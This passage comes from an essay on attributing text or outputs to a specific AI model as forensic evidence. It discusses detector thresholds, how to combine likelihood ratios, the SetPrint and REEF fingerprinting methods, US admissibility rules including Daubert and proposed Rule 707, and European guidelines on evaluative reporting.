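Jabarian and Imas had to set very different thresholds to get these results. Pangram's best threshold was 0.008 for Amazon reviews and 0.999 for résumés, so a score of 0.5 would count as AI for a review and human for a résumé. They chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors, so the reported error rates are probably slightly too low. An investigator should fix the threshold before seeing the disputed text's score. One way is to choose the highest acceptable false positive rate, then find the threshold that achieves it on similar texts.

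The Forensic Science Regulator recommends testing experts on cases where the organisers know the answer, if possible without the experts knowing they are being tested. This should be easier for AI systems than for much physical evidence. A laboratory could set up a dozen services with known models and realistic system prompts, mix the suspect service in with them, and ask an analyst to identify the model behind each one.

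### Counting the same evidence twice

Investigators can multiply the likelihood ratios of two tests only if the tests make mistakes independently. Suppose two tests each match the true model 98% of the time and each wrong model 1% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would match a given wrong model once in 10,000 trials, and the combined ratio would be about 9,600. With 200 equally likely candidates, a model that matched on both tests would be 98% likely to be the source.

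Now suppose that both tests react to the same stylistic trait, such as a habit of hedging, so that when one matches a wrong model, the other does too 90% of the time. Both then match a wrong model in 0.9% of trials, and the combined ratio is at most 109. Adding the second test raises the probability that the suspect is the source from 33% to 35%.

Agreement among several AI judges is weak evidence because the judges can share the same mistake. The three frontier models that mistake Kimi K3 for Claude, for example, would all give an investigator the same wrong answer. Tests that look different can also share a weakness, as next-token agreement and REEF do when applied to models trained on the same data.

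Before combining two methods, an investigator should run both on models known not to be the one in question and count how often both report a match. It is better to pair a behavioural test with evidence that can fail only for different reasons, such as an account record.

### When nothing matches

A failure to match is strong evidence that a suspect is not the source only if the method usually matches the true source. SetPrint, which compares how typing errors change a model's answers, and REEF were both evaluated on the same test of whether one model derives from another. The table shows what their results mean at a false positive rate of 1%, assuming even prior odds that the suspect derives from the other model.

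| Method | Ratio for a match | Ratio for no match | Probability after a match | Probability after no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 98% test above | 98 | 0.02 | 99% | 2% |
| SetPrint | 40 | 0.60 | 98% | 38% |
| REEF | 63 | 0.37 | 98% | 27% |

A match from either of the two real methods is strong evidence, but a failure to match is much weaker evidence. SetPrint misses about 60% of true relationships at this threshold, so "no match" does little to clear a suspect. A suspect may also have altered its identifying patterns or imitated another system's, which would make both matches and non-matches less reliable than the table suggests. Even a very sensitive test can't clear a system that has changed since the incident.

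A match can also be evidence about something other than the question in dispute. The ENFSI guideline gives the example of a man accused of sexual assault who has a woman's DNA on his fingers but says their contact was innocent. A very large likelihood ratio for the DNA being hers would be irrelevant, because nobody disputes whose it is, and it could mislead the court about the assault.

The same thing can happen with a popular open-weight model. The ratio could be enormous when identifying the model but exactly 1 when deciding which of two users ran it. Only logs or other records could settle the second question. Investigators also need custody records for the text or model file they tested. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing such evidence as soon as it is acquired and logging every transfer, so that others can check that nobody has altered it.

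### What American courts ask

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party offering expert testimony to show that the testimony more likely than not will help the judge or jury, is based on enough facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The party does not have to show that the identification itself is probably correct for the testimony to be admitted. A judge could admit a match with a likelihood ratio of 40 and leave the jury to decide how much it proves.

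In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors that can help judges assess whether a scientific method is reliable. They are not a strict checklist. Here is how they might apply to a behavioural method and an activation-based one:

| Factor | SetPrint | REEF |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested it? | Yes, on 149 models and variants with known origins | Yes, on the same collection and in several other studies |
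| Publication and peer review | Published in 2026, so critics have had little time to examine it | Published in 2024, and later papers have challenged its results |
| Known error rate | Misses 60% of true relationships at a 1% false positive rate | Misses 37% at the same rate, but results vary widely between studies |
| Standards for using it | Its developers' prompts and sample sizes | No generally agreed layer, inputs or threshold |
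| General acceptance | Too new to say | Disputed |

Applying either method reliably to a real case could be harder than satisfying this list. SetPrint's published score doesn't measure its error rate for a chatbot with a long hidden prompt, and a shopping assistant might refuse to answer SetPrint's coding questions. An opposing lawyer could reasonably ask for a new test on chatbots like the one in the case.

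REEF avoids those problems if the investigator has the weights, but it would need control models chosen for the case, including siblings of the suspected parent and models trained separately on similar data. Its results would also be easier to defend as evidence of a model's family than of its immediate parent. For now, SetPrint seems better suited to justifying a request for the provider's records than to proving a match in court.

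### AI evidence without an expert

Someone could also ask a frontier model who wrote a message and take the answer to court without an expert. Discussing a similar use of AI, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract posted by Solum, 2026, in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

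Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by applying the requirements of Rule 702 to such evidence. After public comment on the first version, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May but did not recommend adopting it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its answer. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate, could be enough. The committee's example of AI evidence is a program that judges how similar two works of art are, a task similar to judging who wrote a text.

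The draft's accompanying note suggests asking whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent evaluators have examined the system, and whether the opposing side can get access to it. These questions would suit model identification well. A frontier model's answer about authorship would do reasonably well on validation for long texts by the largest labs' models, since Desai and colleagues have published error rates. It would do worse on reproducibility if the provider had since updated the model that gave the answer. If that provider also made one of the suspected models, the opposing side would have a good reason to ask for a different model to assess authorship.

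It is unclear whether the proposed rule will ever take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date more than three years away. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee scheduled a symposium on whether the rule is needed for October 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write AI rules.

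Opponents worry about cost as well as scope. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) describes a concern that the need for technical experts would favour wealthy litigants. A scam victim who can't afford an expert might be unable to use evidence that a bank could easily present. But without some check on reliability, the other side could also present a worthless AI verdict as certain and use it against the victim.

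The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. Under it, a party who claimed that an item was AI-generated would first have to produce evidence of that, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. A match between a disputed photo and an image generator's decoder could serve as that initial evidence.

There is little relevant case law, and it isn't clear that any court has ruled on which AI model produced an output. On AI-generated evidence more broadly, *AI Takes the Stand*, an article on evidence in white-collar cases, cites *In re Celsius Network LLC* as an example of courts excluding such evidence when experts fail to verify the output or explain the method, and *United States v. Sterlingov* as an example of courts admitting it after a party has laid an adequate foundation. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026),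 a witness said that a search of case law as of January had found no attempt to offer a generative model's conclusions without an expert, but other commenters, including the ACLU, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

### Numbers or words

European guidance is more specific about how to report a conclusion. The ENFSI guideline tells experts in every forensic discipline to base their conclusions on a likelihood ratio, which they can give as a number, in words or both. They must derive any wording from the ratio and indicate the ratio's order of magnitude in the report. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) says that the institute has worked this way since 2010, and that examiners usually use phrases such as "much more probable".

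Under the ENFSI guideline, experts should also estimate the probabilities of possible results before they examine the evidence. If they already know the results, the guideline suggests that a colleague who hasn't seen them could make the estimates. This would be useful in AI forensics, where an investigator could try a dozen methods and several thresholds and report only the combination that produced a match.

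Dehghantanha and Homayoun favour grading confidence in each finding as high, medium or low. They consider even internal evidence, such as activations, an indicator rather than automatic proof of cause. They also note that the field lacks agreed standards of evidence and good ways to measure the uncertainty of black-box findings. Until it has them, investigators may be more honest if they report a grade instead of a number. A ratio of 40 can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, because the test collection behind it may look nothing like the population of systems that could have caused the incident. Nobody knows how many private fine-tunes of Qwen exist or how they would score.

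Grades such as "high" can mean different things to an engineer and a juror. The fictional case also ties confidence closely to access, which is a poor measure of how much a finding proves. An investigator who has both models' weights and finds a REEF score of 0.72 has learned very little, while an outsider with a victim's logs may have a server name that almost settles the question of identity.

The sharper disagreement is about what to do when data are scarce. The ENFSI guideline lets experts draw on experience if they can explain the grounds for their opinion. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects ratios based on personal probabilities, and also describes problems with replacing the number with a verbal expression. By the paper's standard, an expert could rarely justify a numerical ratio for an AI system today, because few methods have had their error rates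 measured under conditions like those of a real case.

The stricter view seems right for AI identification. Examiners of glass or footwear marks may base their judgement on decades of casework, but nobody has comparable experience with models that are a few months old. If the right data don't exist, an expert can still describe the match as a lead. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this "investigative" interpretation, which offers explanations for a finding without indicating how strongly the finding supports any of them.

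If relevant data exist, a report can give a number and state its limits. For SetPrint, the report might read: "This result is about 40 times as probable if the service's model derives from model A as if it does not. That figure comes from a public test collection. We have not measured it for services with long system prompts, and the result does not show who operated the service."
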